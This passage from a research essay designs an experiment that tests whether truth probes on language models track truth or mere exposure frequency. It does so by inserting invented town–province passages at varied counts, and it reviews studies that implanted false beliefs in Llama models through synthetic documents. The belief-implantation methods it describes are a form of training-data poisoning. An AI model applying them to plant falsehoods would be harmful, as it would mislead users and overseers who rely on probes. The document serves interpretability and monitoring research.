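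The researcher creates 400 such towns and randomly assigns each pair a count of 500 or 5,000 passages, with 100 towns for each of the four combinations. Each province is the true one as often as it is the false one, and appears equally often at each count. The total is 2.2 million passages, which at 100 tokens each would make up about 0.1% of a 210-billion-token run like Bordt and Pawelczyk's.

After training, a probe fitted on ordinary true and false statements scores both statements about each town. The result is the share of towns for which the true statement scores higher. The table gives the expected shares for three constructed probes. If a probe detects truth, being true raises a statement's score by one standard deviation, and if it detects familiarity, a tenfold increase in pair exposure raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations.

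| Passages with true pair | Passages with false pair | Probe detects familiarity | Probe detects truth | Probe detects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 86% | 76% | 96% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 14% | 76% | 36% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 76% | 76% |

With 100 towns per row, each share has a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points or less. The third row would separate the three probes clearly. An ordinary truth dataset mostly resembles the second row, where all three do well.

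If the share stays high in every row, the probe detects something other than pair exposure. The test statements should also use a sentence form that appears nowhere in the inserted passages, to rule out familiar wording. Shares near 50% in every row could mean that the model didn't learn the facts or that the probe doesn't work on invented names. Asking the model where each town is would help distinguish these two explanations.

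A probe that follows frequency is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to treat the more frequent province as correct. If the model answers "Teskia" but the probe scores "Dovrel is in Varnow" higher, the probe is probably detecting familiarity. If the model also answers "Varnow", the probe may be correctly detecting what the model has learned. A second probe, trained on half of the towns with all four combinations equally represented, could show whether the hidden states contain a truth signal that the original probe missed.

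The false passages must not simply contradict the true ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when both solutions had the same length. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give it 50%. Similarly, if the inserted text placed Dovrel in both provinces equally often and gave no other clue, a truth probe might have nothing to detect.

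A researcher who includes outright false claims in the text can give the model a clue that they are false by putting them in documents with other falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy models learned to use this kind of clue, and it has some basis in real text. In a set of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be labeled as certainly not having happened.

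Krestnikov's experiment also shows why each town should have a single false province. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 77.6% of the probability against the one error that appeared in training, but 59.0% against every error the generator could have produced. Spreading the false passages over several provinces would likewise lower the probability of each false statement relative to the true one.

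Small models limit what a null result can establish. In the entity comparisons, OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13B and 32B models did. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds also suggest that a 1B model may need several thousand occurrences before it represents a fact linearly, so the rows with 500 true passages could fail for that reason alone. Invented facts are another limitation. A model can check a claim about a real city against what it knows of the city's history, neighbors and famous residents, so a probe that passes on an invented city like Dovrel might behave differently on a real one like Lyon.

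### The closest test so far

No published study appears to have run this crossed test on a truth probe. The closest is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished model, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. It then applied a truth probe trained on unrelated general knowledge. For most claims, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The only exceptions were the most implausible claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

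This result shows that a truth probe's output can shift to match altered training text, but the documents both raised the false claim's exposure and changed the model's answers. The probe could have been responding to either. Slocum and colleagues also got a high rate of reversals by giving the model a persuasive prompt without further training, so a probe's output can reverse without a change in training exposure.

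A second experiment came closer to holding exposure equal. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of these facts and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Exposure to the synthetic documents can't easily explain this, because the model was also trained on such documents for the implanted true facts.

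Pretraining exposure could still explain the result, since the original corpus would have supported many of the true facts and contradicted many of the false ones. The falsehoods the probe missed fit that explanation. They included every false claim about events after the model's training cutoff, which the original corpus could not have contradicted, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. The same pattern would also appear if the probe detected the model's prior knowledge.

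Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, but for this comparison they report only the model's answers, which typically began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Running a truth probe on those models, and implanting invented true facts at the same counts, would approximate the crossed test with much less compute than a new pretraining run and would allow the use of a 70B model. The main drawback is that further training on a narrow topic makes models bring it up in loosely related conversations. Mixing in web text reduced this effect, but a probe might still register implanted facts as more familiar than facts that appeared in the same number of pretraining documents.
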